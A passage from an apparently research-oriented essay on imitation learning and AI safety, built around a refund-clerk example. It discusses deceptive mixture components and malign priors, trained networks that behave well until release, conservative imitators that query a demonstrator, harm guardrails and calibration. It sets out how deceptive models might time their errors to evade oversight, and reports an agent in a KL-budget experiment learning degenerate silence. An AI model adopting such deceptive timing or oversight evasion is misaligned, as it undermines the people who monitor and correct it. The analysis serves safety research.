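Training can remove self-delusion if the expert is available. In the scheme of Ortega and colleagues, the model acts, and then the expert, who knows the hidden fact, shows what he would have done at that point. The model's loss is the log loss on the expert's action, while its own action stays in the history. A fixed file of demonstrations doesn't allow this, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record shows only what followed the recorded action. Another record that starts with the model's action may come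 from a case in which the hidden fact was different. A larger file has the same problem, so some assumption about the hidden fact has to come from outside the file.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks where hidden information becomes clearer during an episode. They prove that an imitator trained on the results of its own actions learns to recover from poor early choices. An imitator trained only on the expert's records treats its own earlier choices as the expert's and often keeps repeating them.

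Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the delusion, even without an expert. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to its training data will confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because Douglas and colleagues also include what the environment did next in the training data. If the assistant were retrained on its replies alone, it would become more confident that refunds follow the words "your parcel is lost". If the data also showed parcels arriving after the assistant had called them lost, it would learn not to treat those words as evidence of a loss. But the proof applies to a model that picks the actions most associated with reaching a goal. Retraining moves that model towards the best policy for the goal, which may not be the clerk's policy.

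## Can a deceptive component of the mixture choose where the permitted errors fall?

If the weights change only in response to the clerk's answers, no customer can raise a component's weight just by writing to the firm. But a component may already hold a large share of the weight, and the regret bound does not determine when it can use that share to do harm.

A deceptive component could match the true model of the clerk on every letter but one, where it gives probability 1 to disclosing an address. Because the two agree on all the other letters, those letters don't change the ratio of their weights. A component's influence on a prediction is its share of the current weight, so a deceptive component with a thousandth of the weight adds one in a thousand to the risk of a disclosure. If it outweighs the true model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and the other components have dropped out, the mixture is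 almost certain to disclose the address and gives the clerk's real answer a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

When the clerk answers, the mixture loses about 100 bits and the deceptive component loses all its weight. The regret bound always permits this loss. No weight can exceed one, so a component can outweigh the true model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ only if the true model's prior weight is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound is then at least 100 bits. If the clerk's model takes a megabyte, the bound is eight million bits, which is enough for 80,000 errors of this size. If the clerk never answers the letter, the deceptive component keeps its weight and can cause the same kind of error again.

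A deceptive component can also use up its lead slowly. Suppose the clerk refuses one late claim in four, and the component predicts a refusal with probability one in five. Each late claim then reduces the component's lead by about 0.011 bits on average. A lead of 100 bits lasts for more than 9,000 late claims, over which the mixture's drafts grant about 470 more refunds than the clerk would.

Deceptive components are less dangerous if they err on different letters. Suppose the true model and a million deceptive ones have equal weights, and each deceptive component errs on a different letter. On each of those letters, the mixture gives the false answer a probability of only one in a million. A predictor that used only one of the heaviest components at a time could make a million errors, because each error might eliminate only one component. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner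 Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about his imitator, Michael Cohen explains that the error bound grows with log(1/w) for a full mixture, but with 1/w for a predictor that uses one model at a time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that training a neural network looks more like a search for one good model. A full mixture also loses this protection if all million components give the same false answer to the same letter. It then gives that answer nearly all the probability and loses about 20 bits.

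### A variant for every model

A rich model class always contains deceptive components, because adding a condition to any model's program gives a variant that copies the model until some event and then acts differently. The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper puts a lower bound on the combined weight of such variants.

The proof uses an event that is easy to describe and has not happened yet, such as the arrival of the millionth letter. Once it occurs, each variant searches for a policy that scores above some target on a given goal, and follows that policy. The extra length is at most

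Δ = bits to describe the event + bits to describe the goal + bits to describe a stopping number + a constant,

where the constant covers the code for the search and the condition. The stopping number is the target score multiplied by the mixture's probability for the whole history so far. That probability is tiny after a long history, but the target can be rounded down. Stating such a number to within one per cent takes about 7 bits for its leading digits. If the history contains a trillion bits, its order of magnitude takes another 50 or so.

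Each variant therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) of its original's prior weight, and it keeps at least that ratio until the event. The proof then adds up the weights of the variants of all the models, good and bad. The originals' weights always sum to one, so when the event occurs the variants together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, however much the mixture has learned about the clerk.

This is a danger when a second process looks for high scores, but not for an ordinary imitator that samples its replies from the mixture. If Δ is 100, the theorem guarantees the variants a share of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to affect sampled replies in practice.

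### One payment for a permanent change

Suppose developers train an agent for reward while limiting its KL divergence from the mixture. From the event onwards, the mixture assigns any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy assigns it. That policy's divergence from the mixture, summed over all the remaining steps, is therefore at most Δ bits. If Δ is 100, a limit of about 69 nats (100 bits) is enough for the agent to abandon the clerk's behaviour permanently.

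The agent incurs the penalty only once because the mixture in this theorem updates its weights on the agent's actions as evidence about the demonstrator. After a few uncharacteristic actions, the variants hold most of the weight, so the mixture assigns high probability to more such actions. If the weights did not depend on the agent's actions, as under the rule that counts only the clerk's answers, the agent might incur a penalty of up to Δ bits for every action.

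The agent can also imitate the mixture without using any of its budget until a suitable event occurs, and use the whole budget then. For any fixed budget, suitable events eventually run out, because only finitely many events have short descriptions. But they run out extremely slowly, because new ones keep arising as time passes. For example, the billionth letter is as unprecedented as the millionth was, and almost as easy to describe.

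Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence, an option Cohen and colleagues consider, would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its goal, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the clerk. If optimal actions are the dangerous ones, this is worse than a KL limit, which rules out anything to which the imitator gives zero probability.

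The theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it or that high scores are harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for the harm separately, based on cases where a reward only roughly matches what the designers want.

### A teacher who stops talking

Their experiment tests part of this reasoning on Mixtral-8x7B, used as a raw text predictor. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the experiment capped the agent's divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

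With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and the empty lines left room for many more exchanges. The first few silences used most of the nats. After those, Mixtral assigned silence a high probability, so continuing it added very little to the total. With 10 nats, the agent could not enforce silence completely but used almost its whole budget moving towards it. In comparisons of pairs of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent.

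A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people Mixtral had learned from than from Mixtral's own. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, silence made up about the same share of the teacher's lines at 10 nats and a larger share at 20, as one would expect if the agent uses the budget only at the start.

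The evidence comes from six trained agents; the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting change to a simple behaviour. But the agents did not need an unprecedented event to make this change, and nothing suggests that Mixtral contained anything deceptive. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score, so the experiment did not test whether high-scoring behaviour is simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues concede.

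### Programs that contain a civilisation

An imitator that nobody optimises against is in danger only if deceptive components have a substantial share of the weight. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is unlikely. They begin by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. This is a fair presumption, but a predictor can be excellent by every cumulative measure and still fail once, as in the 100-bit example, so the argument has to rest on how much weight the deceptive components have.

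Every variant in the theorem is longer than its original, so no variant of the true model can outweigh it. To outweigh the true model, a deceptive component would have to be a shorter program and predict the clerk equally well until it errs. Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's mixture may contain such programs. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the core of the argument is that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the mixture's predictions and succeed.

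Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that predictors like the mixture might exist elsewhere, and that such a predictor gives weight to any program whose output matches its data. They could then make their universe output a copy of data that matter to someone's decisions, such as the clerk's replies. Once the predictor relied on their program, they could output one false prediction that served them. The program needs no code for their intelligence or their plan, because both arise from running its laws.

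This program might be shorter than the honest one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the honest program needs 500 bits for the laws of our universe and 400 to locate the clerk's replies in it, 900 in total. The rival needs 450 bits for its own universe and the place where its output appears, plus 350 to settle which data the inhabitants copy. That makes 800 bits, so the rival outweighs the honest program by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Its advantage is that the inhabitants choose only among data that matter to a decision, while the honest program's 400 bits have to pick out the clerk's desk from everywhere in the universe, including the insides of stars.

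Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest program can have the same advantage, because it can draw directly from whatever distribution the inhabitants draw from. In the example, a definition of "data that matter to a decision" then replaces the 450 bits for the other universe. If the definition takes 400 bits, the honest program needs 750 and outweighs the rival by a factor of 2⁵⁰. If it takes 550, the honest program gains nothing and the rival keeps its lead. The reply therefore depends on whether defining importance directly takes fewer bits than specifying a universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves, and nobody has calculated either number.

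Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to think the direct definition is shorter. The first is that intelligent beings would not necessarily attempt this, because the scheme is impractical, its benefit is abstract, and they could never check whether it had worked. This is plausible, but it may add little to the rival's length, only about 10 bits if one such civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt. Their second reason is that if the rival were the simpler explanation of the data, we should believe it about our own lives as well.

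*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives a possible answer to this second reason. Its author had been sceptical for much the same reason as Cohen and Hutter, but came to see a relevant difference between the mixture and us. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, probably a brain or a computer. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't include this assumption, so it assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot's camera, a coincidence that the rival explains. On this view, we can consistently reject an explanation to which the mixture gives significant weight, because the mixture starts from a worse prior.

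The author still concludes that the mixture is probably not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple and produce life early, since specifying a later moment in its history takes more bits. Its inhabitants would need huge computing resources and a strong wish to influence universes they will never see. The rival also loses weight whenever an obvious moment for a false prediction passes without one, but this helps less than it seems to, because simple unprecedented events run out so slowly.

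The argument also needs programs with unlimited running time. A class limited to fast programs, like the one that makes the imitator of Cohen and colleagues computable, excludes programs that simulate a universe in full. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader proposes such a limit and points out that the bound on total error still holds. Another replies that a fast program could still contain a good predictor with goals of its own, which could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. The bound does not rule this out, because it allows the whole excess to fall on one letter. A time limit removes Christiano's route to a short deceptive program, but other routes may remain.

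### Must a deceptive program be longer than an honest one?

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen gives a more general reason for optimism. To keep its weight, a deceptive model has to compute what the clerk would do and also decide when and how to deviate. The part that predicts the clerk would be a good model by itself, and it seems that this part must be simpler than the whole.

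Christiano answers that a subroutine is not always simpler than the program containing it. A short program can generate and run a much longer one, which then takes more bits to write down than the program that generated it. A compact deceptive program might likewise arrive at a long, accurate model of the clerk by reasoning. Cohen could reply that an honest program can do the same reasoning and leave out the betrayal. Christiano thinks the real difficulty lies in this step. If it always worked, he adds, one could simply use the shortest model and would need no further solution.

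Christiano is right about subroutines, but Cohen's argument still limits the ratio. Suppose a deceptive program computes the clerk's true probabilities at some point. An honest program can run the deceptive one and output those probabilities instead of the deceptive program's final answer. This takes at most one extra instruction, which specifies where to find the probabilities. If that instruction is 100 bits long, the deceptive program can outweigh the honest one by a factor of at most about 2¹⁰⁰.

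The length of the instruction depends on the deceptive program's structure. If the program is a copy that deviates after an event, deleting the condition is enough, so the honest program is shorter. If it simulates a civilisation, the instruction would have to locate one calculation among everything happening in a simulated universe, which could take hundreds of bits. The false prediction needs no such instruction, because the inhabitants put it where the program already reads its output.

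Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argues that if models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and it would be surprising if the lengths of the shortest honest and deceptive models were that close. Cohen's best guess is that the honest model is shorter. Christiano's argument is compatible with that guess, since it suggests a large gap but doesn't show which model is shorter. If the honest model is 100 bits shorter, a single deceptive rival has a share of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and an ordinary imitator can ignore it, but if the honest model is 100 bits longer, the mixture follows the rival. The ratio also affects how often a cautious imitator would have to consult the clerk.

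### The same argument about trained networks

A related argument concerns trained networks, which have no explicit prior weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a trained network might contain a goal-directed part that behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in that work concern reinforcement learning, and make two objections to applying the argument to imitators.

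They first argue that a deceptive component would have no reason to believe that it exists on a computer and will act again after the next update, because predicting the clerk well doesn't require that belief. This is convincing for a network trained only on a clerk's letters, but less so for a language model, which learns from a great deal of text about how developers train and release language models. A model that has learned these facts may still not apply them to its own output.

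Their second objection resembles Cohen's argument about length. During training, the only useful thing the deceptive part does is approve the output of another part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so they expect training to replace the deceptive part or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive. If the network assigns the same probabilities to the clerk's past answers with either the deceptive part or the constant, its log loss on the file is also the same. Whether the deceptive part survives then depends on which kinds of network the training procedure favours.

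## Does asking the demonstrator for help bound the harm, and at what cost?

On the late claim in December, the mixture gave the clerk's refusal a probability of about one in a million, even though one of its two models predicted the refusal with certainty. A predictor that checked whether its models' predictions agreed could have asked the clerk before replying. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

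### The lowest probability in the top set

The developers choose a small positive threshold α. For each letter, the imitator ranks its models of the clerk by current weight. The top set contains every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

For each possible answer, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and sends the answer with exactly that probability. These lowest probabilities add up to one only if the models agree completely. The shortfall is the probability of a query, in which the clerk answers the letter and the imitator updates its weights:

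θ = 1 − the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability in the top set.

Suppose the top set contains the lenient and strict models, which give a refund probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The lowest probability either model gives is 0.3 for a refund and 0.1 for a refusal, so the imitator grants the claim with probability 0.3, refuses it with probability 0.1 and asks the clerk with the remaining 0.6. On the December claim, the lowest probability for each answer is zero, so the imitator always asks, provided that α is small enough to keep the second model, whose weight is 2⁻²⁰, in the top set.

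This rule provides the upper bound that a Bayes mixture lacks. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an answer on its own with a higher probability than the clerk would. When it asks, the clerk's own probabilities apply. Counting both routes, an answer is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be from the clerk, and so at most twice as likely, which means an answer the clerk would never give has probability zero.

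### What the theorems guarantee

All the results assume realizability, with some prior weight w on the clerk's true policy. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns the condition that the ceiling depends on:

the probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w. At each step, the inverse's next value, averaged over the clerk's possible answers, is no higher than its current value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and α is one in a billion, the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is therefore at most about one in a thousand.

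Theorem 1 limits the queries. If |A| is the number of possible actions,

the expected sum, over all steps, of θ³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries, so the clerk must stay available even as the query rate falls towards zero. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million letters and 63,000 times in the first billion.

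Theorem 5 covers any bad event B that might happen within t steps. Let P(B) be its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / (27 P(B))) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3 P(B)^(1/3)))]³.

This bound shrinks to zero as P(B) does, but only about as fast as one over the cube of log(1/P(B)). Adding α/w to it gives a bound on B itself. The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning the customers and the clerk react to a reply the same way whoever wrote it.

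For a single forbidden act, the ceiling already gives a much better bound. If the clerk would disclose an address with probability at most p on any letter, the chance that the imitator discloses one within t letters is at most 2pt + α/w. If p is one in a billion and there are a million letters, this is about three in a thousand for the values of α and w above. Theorem 5 matters for harm that builds up from ordinary acts, such as needless refunds that cost little individually but might ruin the firm if there were ten thousand of them. At each letter, the imitator can raise the probability of a whole correspondence by a factor of up to 1 + θ, and these factors multiply.

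The ceiling also fixes the weakness that reinforcement learning exploits in a Bayes mixture. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that, as long as the true model is in the top set, an agent diverges at least as much from the conservative imitator as from the demonstrator. Limiting its divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. But the agent must sometimes refuse to choose, because the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one.

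### Half a million models of a travel agent

The experiment in Cohen and colleagues' first paper uses the travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature to occur with a particular probability. A client leaves if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the set the client wants. The class contains 3¹², or 531,441, models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴.

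In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of recommendations. Twenty runs are too few to rule out an occasional loss. Even if a client left in one run in twenty on average, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no losses in 20 runs.

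The rule was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The model with the most weight gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because the top set still contained a model that gave it that probability.

If all the models start with equal weights, Theorem 1 bounds the sum of θ³ in this example at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That sum cannot exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps anyway, so the theorem doesn't explain why the imitator asked so rarely. Theorem 5 is also too weak to be useful here, because its bound is below one only for events whose probability under the travel agent is less than e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. Raising α to 10⁻⁸ would still keep the true model's chance of leaving the top set to at most half a per cent, but it would only lower the bound on queries to about 2 × 10³².

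The imitator did well because the models in this class disagree about ordinary recommendations, so each answer from the travel agent counts against thousands of them. Theorem 1 must hold for every class, including those whose models agree almost everywhere. The 487 queries are therefore weak evidence of how many queries the imitator would need for a class with deceptive components, which differ from the true model only on the letters where they do harm.

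### A query for every model

Paul Christiano describes such a class of hypotheses in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It contains N equally weighted hypotheses about a person who follows a fixed rule, and the imitator faces N decisions that could each lead to catastrophe. On every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Usually the lone hypothesis is wrong, but on one decision it is the true one and the majority's answer is catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so to be safe it has to keep asking for help until that decision comes, which may mean asking on all N.

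A Bayes mixture would follow the majority every time and make one serious error. With a million hypotheses, a cautious imitator may need to query the demonstrator a million times to prevent that error. The number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, as can the number of errors made by a predictor that uses one model at a time. Christiano thinks the true model of a person probably has a prior weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

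His case also explains a small part of the gap in the toy example. A class of 531,441 models built in this way could require about half a million queries, a thousand times as many as the travel agent answered. Theorem 1's bound is still more than 10⁴⁴ times larger. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could remove the dependence on α⁻³, so the rest of the gap may exist because the proof is too loose or because there are worse cases that nobody has found.

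Michael Cohen replies that real model classes are less adversarial, at least at first. Most models that start with more weight than the truth will mispredict any given piece of text, so early answers eliminate large shares of the weight, and the number of queries at this stage grows only with log(1/w). Once the only competing models with substantial weight are deceptive ones that predict well, the number of further queries depends on how much weight they have relative to the truth.

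Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turns this into a sketch of an algorithm for deterministic hypotheses and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Somebody has to supply δ, a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior weight, and ε, an upper bound on the total prior weight of all the deceptive hypotheses. The algorithm first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each answer. It gives the answer with more weight if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other one, or if the lead is greater than ε, since the same answer would then win without the deceptive hypotheses. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

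While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each query removes about half of that weight. This takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which takes about ε/δ further queries. The total is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With δ at 2⁻²⁰ and ε at 2⁻¹⁷, that is about 25 queries instead of a million.

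Christiano accepts the sketch for people who follow fixed rules, but for people who behave randomly he expects about (ε/δ)² queries, because a deceptive model could then do harm through small shifts in its probabilities. Either way, the result depends on ε/δ, which he thinks may well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The sketch also assumes that any predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe. Kosoy herself notes a difficulty with this kind of assumption, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

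### Would deceptive models err at different times?

A high ratio doesn't by itself require many queries, because one answer from the clerk eliminates a single deceptive model, however much weight it has. Christiano answers that if a deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be about 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive models shorter than the true one, because adding extra bits to the first produces others. If those bits do nothing, all the copies err on the same letter and one answer eliminates them together. But if the bits specify when to err, each copy may need its own query.

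Cohen expects many deceptive models to err at the same time, because some moments offer far more influence than others. Spreading out the errors would help the deceptive models as a group by using up the questions the demonstrator is willing to answer, but a model that errs early loses its weight and gains nothing if others succeed later. Christiano objects that erring when many others do is a bad choice for each individual model, since the imitator is almost certain to ask for help then. If there are a billion competent deceptive models and the demonstrator will answer fewer questions than that, at least some of the models should find a moment when the imitator doesn't ask.

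For a fixed α, Cohen's argument is stronger. The imitator asks for help when models in the top set disagree, so an error by any of them causes a query, even when nothing seemed unusual. Another commenter suggests that the deceptive models could all copy the true model until it drops out of the top set and then err together. Theorem 2 limits the probability of that to α/w. But Christiano's argument still matters for the number of queries, which can affect safety. If the operators tire of answering and raise α, the true model may leave the top set, and a deceptive model that has waited can then succeed.

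### Refusing an action instead of asking about it

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set to estimate harm. Their models, which they call theories, predict an action's consequences, including whether it does harm. Before the system acts, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set gives to the proposed action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. If α is less than δ × w (δ now being the accepted chance of failure), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate for every action at every time. This holds because the true theory is in the top set with that probability, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as large as the true theory's.

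This doesn't require a demonstrator on call, but it does require data about harm and theories that cover the world as well as one person's behaviour. Recorded harm may also differ from actual harm. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the top set until then, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

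Bounding the harm this way makes an agent excessively cautious, an effect Bengio and colleagues measured in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, knowing only that one of 1,024 equally likely rules determined the rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold killed it. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near one, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to those of a simple average over all the possible rules, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Guaranteeing the bound with 95 per cent probability would require α below about 0.00005 (0.05/1,024), near the end of the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything.

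### Asking when a letter looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior weights. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor (the paper's term for the demonstrator). Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes these chances. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's.

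They assume local generalization instead of a prior. This means that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the added risk of catastrophe is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem is negative. If the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret tends to one, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive where the mentor certainly would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and decides by coin toss which of two actions is right in each, so an answer about one section gives the agent no information about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one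 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about one in 80,000.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because that theorem allows a more complicated demonstrator for each larger T, while Cohen and colleagues keep the same demonstrator, with the same prior weight, however long the process runs. A demonstrator with 10,000 independent coin tosses in his policy would have a prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound on queries would be correspondingly huge.

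Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem requires a known class of policies that is learnable in the standard online sense. When there are two actions and an adversary chooses the inputs, this means the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. That dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Its regret and its query rate fall to zero as T grows.

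*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some errors are permanent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost after a permanent error counts against the agent. The agent's average shortfall per step still tends to zero. The proof bounds the total shortfall over T steps by T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem.

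Both rates fall very slowly, however. If n numbers describe an input, the number of queries grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks for help on 53 per cent of the first million letters if n is 10, and on 93 per cent if n is 100. The 2025 paper suggests that an initial file of demonstrations could reduce the number of queries considerably. It also lists two other limits: the agent has to know the policy class and measure distances between inputs perfectly.

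A perfect distance measure is a strong assumption when somebody is trying to deceive the system. A letter asking for "my address" and one asking for "her address" differ by one word, but the clerk would treat them very differently. Local generalization holds only if the distance measure puts these letters far apart, and an attacker will look for pairs that it puts too close together.

### What a trained network lacks

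A trained network is one setting of its parameters, so it provides no weighted list of rival models from which to form a top set. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call their own imitator intractable and say that finding a practical approximation is an open problem. Training several networks and comparing them might be a step towards an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant explanations of the data.

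Existing systems that ask for help use substitutes for a posterior. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes some that ask when several networks disagree and one that trains a separate classifier to recognise unsafe situations. Its own method asks when a situation is unlike the existing data. Theorem 2 covers none of these signals. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to estimate the posterior itself, but warn that adversarial inputs can fool the network and that the agent whose actions it checks might learn to find its loopholes.

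The developers also need to know w to set α, but a network doesn't come with a known w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general way to estimate it. If α is above w, Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. Dividing α by ten makes it ten times less likely that the true model ever drops out, but multiplies the bound on queries by a thousand. If the shortest program for the clerk is a megabyte long and α is no greater than w, the bound on queries exceeds 2 to the power of 32 million.

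The clerk also has to be available for as long as the system runs, and to answer before a reply goes out. The timing matters because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, help is most useful before an irreversible step. Theorem 1 holds whoever writes the letters, so a hostile customer cannot push the expected sum of θ³ above the bound, but the bound is high enough to let him flood the clerk with strange requests. Christiano has a related worry that many cautious systems could stop to ask at the same moment. If nobody answers, the imitator can only withhold its reply. It also learns nothing from the letter, so it will stop again at the next similar one.

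## What can be promised when no model in the class is right?

Every theorem about the top set assumes that the clerk's true policy has some prior weight. If the class omits that policy, those theorems guarantee nothing, and the regret bound guarantees only that a Bayes mixture predicts nearly as well as the best of its wrong components. Another line of research drops the assumption and requires only that the forecaster's probabilities agree with the outcomes under a stated list of statistical tests. The forecaster can do this on every sequence, even if an adaptive adversary chooses the outcomes.

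Calibration is the best-known goal of this kind. A forecaster of refunds is calibrated if the clerk grants about 70 per cent of the claims to which the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance, and likewise for every other forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100 and 0 per cent and is always right, and the other announces 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none).

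### An opponent who reads the forecast first

Dawid and Oakes proved that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) recounts. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that the opponent from earlier, who always picks the less likely bit, defeats any such method. Whenever the forecaster gives rain a 40 per cent chance, for example, it rains. Oakes (1985) instead draws each outcome at random, with a probability that depends on the forecast but never equals it. Among days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain then settles at a value other than the forecast.

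Past outcomes fully determine a Bayes mixture's prediction, so this opponent defeats it too. Yet a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* discusses Dawid's question of whether that certainty is rational.

The solution is to randomise. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent, and the opponent has to fix the outcome before the toss. Even if the opponent knows the whole method, he can't make refunds follow one forecast more often than the other, except by luck. Both forecasts are nearly right if he grants half the claims, and if he grants them all, both are too low and the forecaster switches to higher ones. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a randomising forecaster can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as he likes,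 whatever the sequence. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out that randomising doesn't help if the opponent sees the selected forecast before fixing the outcome.

Strict calibration also judges forecasts separately even when they are almost equal. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 0.499 and 0.501 against the opponent who picks the less likely bit. Refunds follow every 0.499 and refusals every 0.501, so the forecasts fail strict calibration badly. Under a test that treats such close forecasts almost alike, the errors cancel. A deterministic method can pass tests that change gradually with the forecast, even if the opponent sees each forecast before he chooses.

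### Keeping an account of past errors

That method is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a short general version. Let y be 1 if the clerk grants a claim and 0 if he refuses, and let p be the forecast probability that he grants it. Each test assigns a number to every combination of letter and forecast. The test's account is the running sum of that number times the error, y − p. If the account is far from zero, the errors follow a pattern that the test detects.

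Before each forecast, the method combines the accounts into one function of the candidate forecast p:

S(p) = the sum, over all tests, of (the test's account so far) × (the test's value at p).

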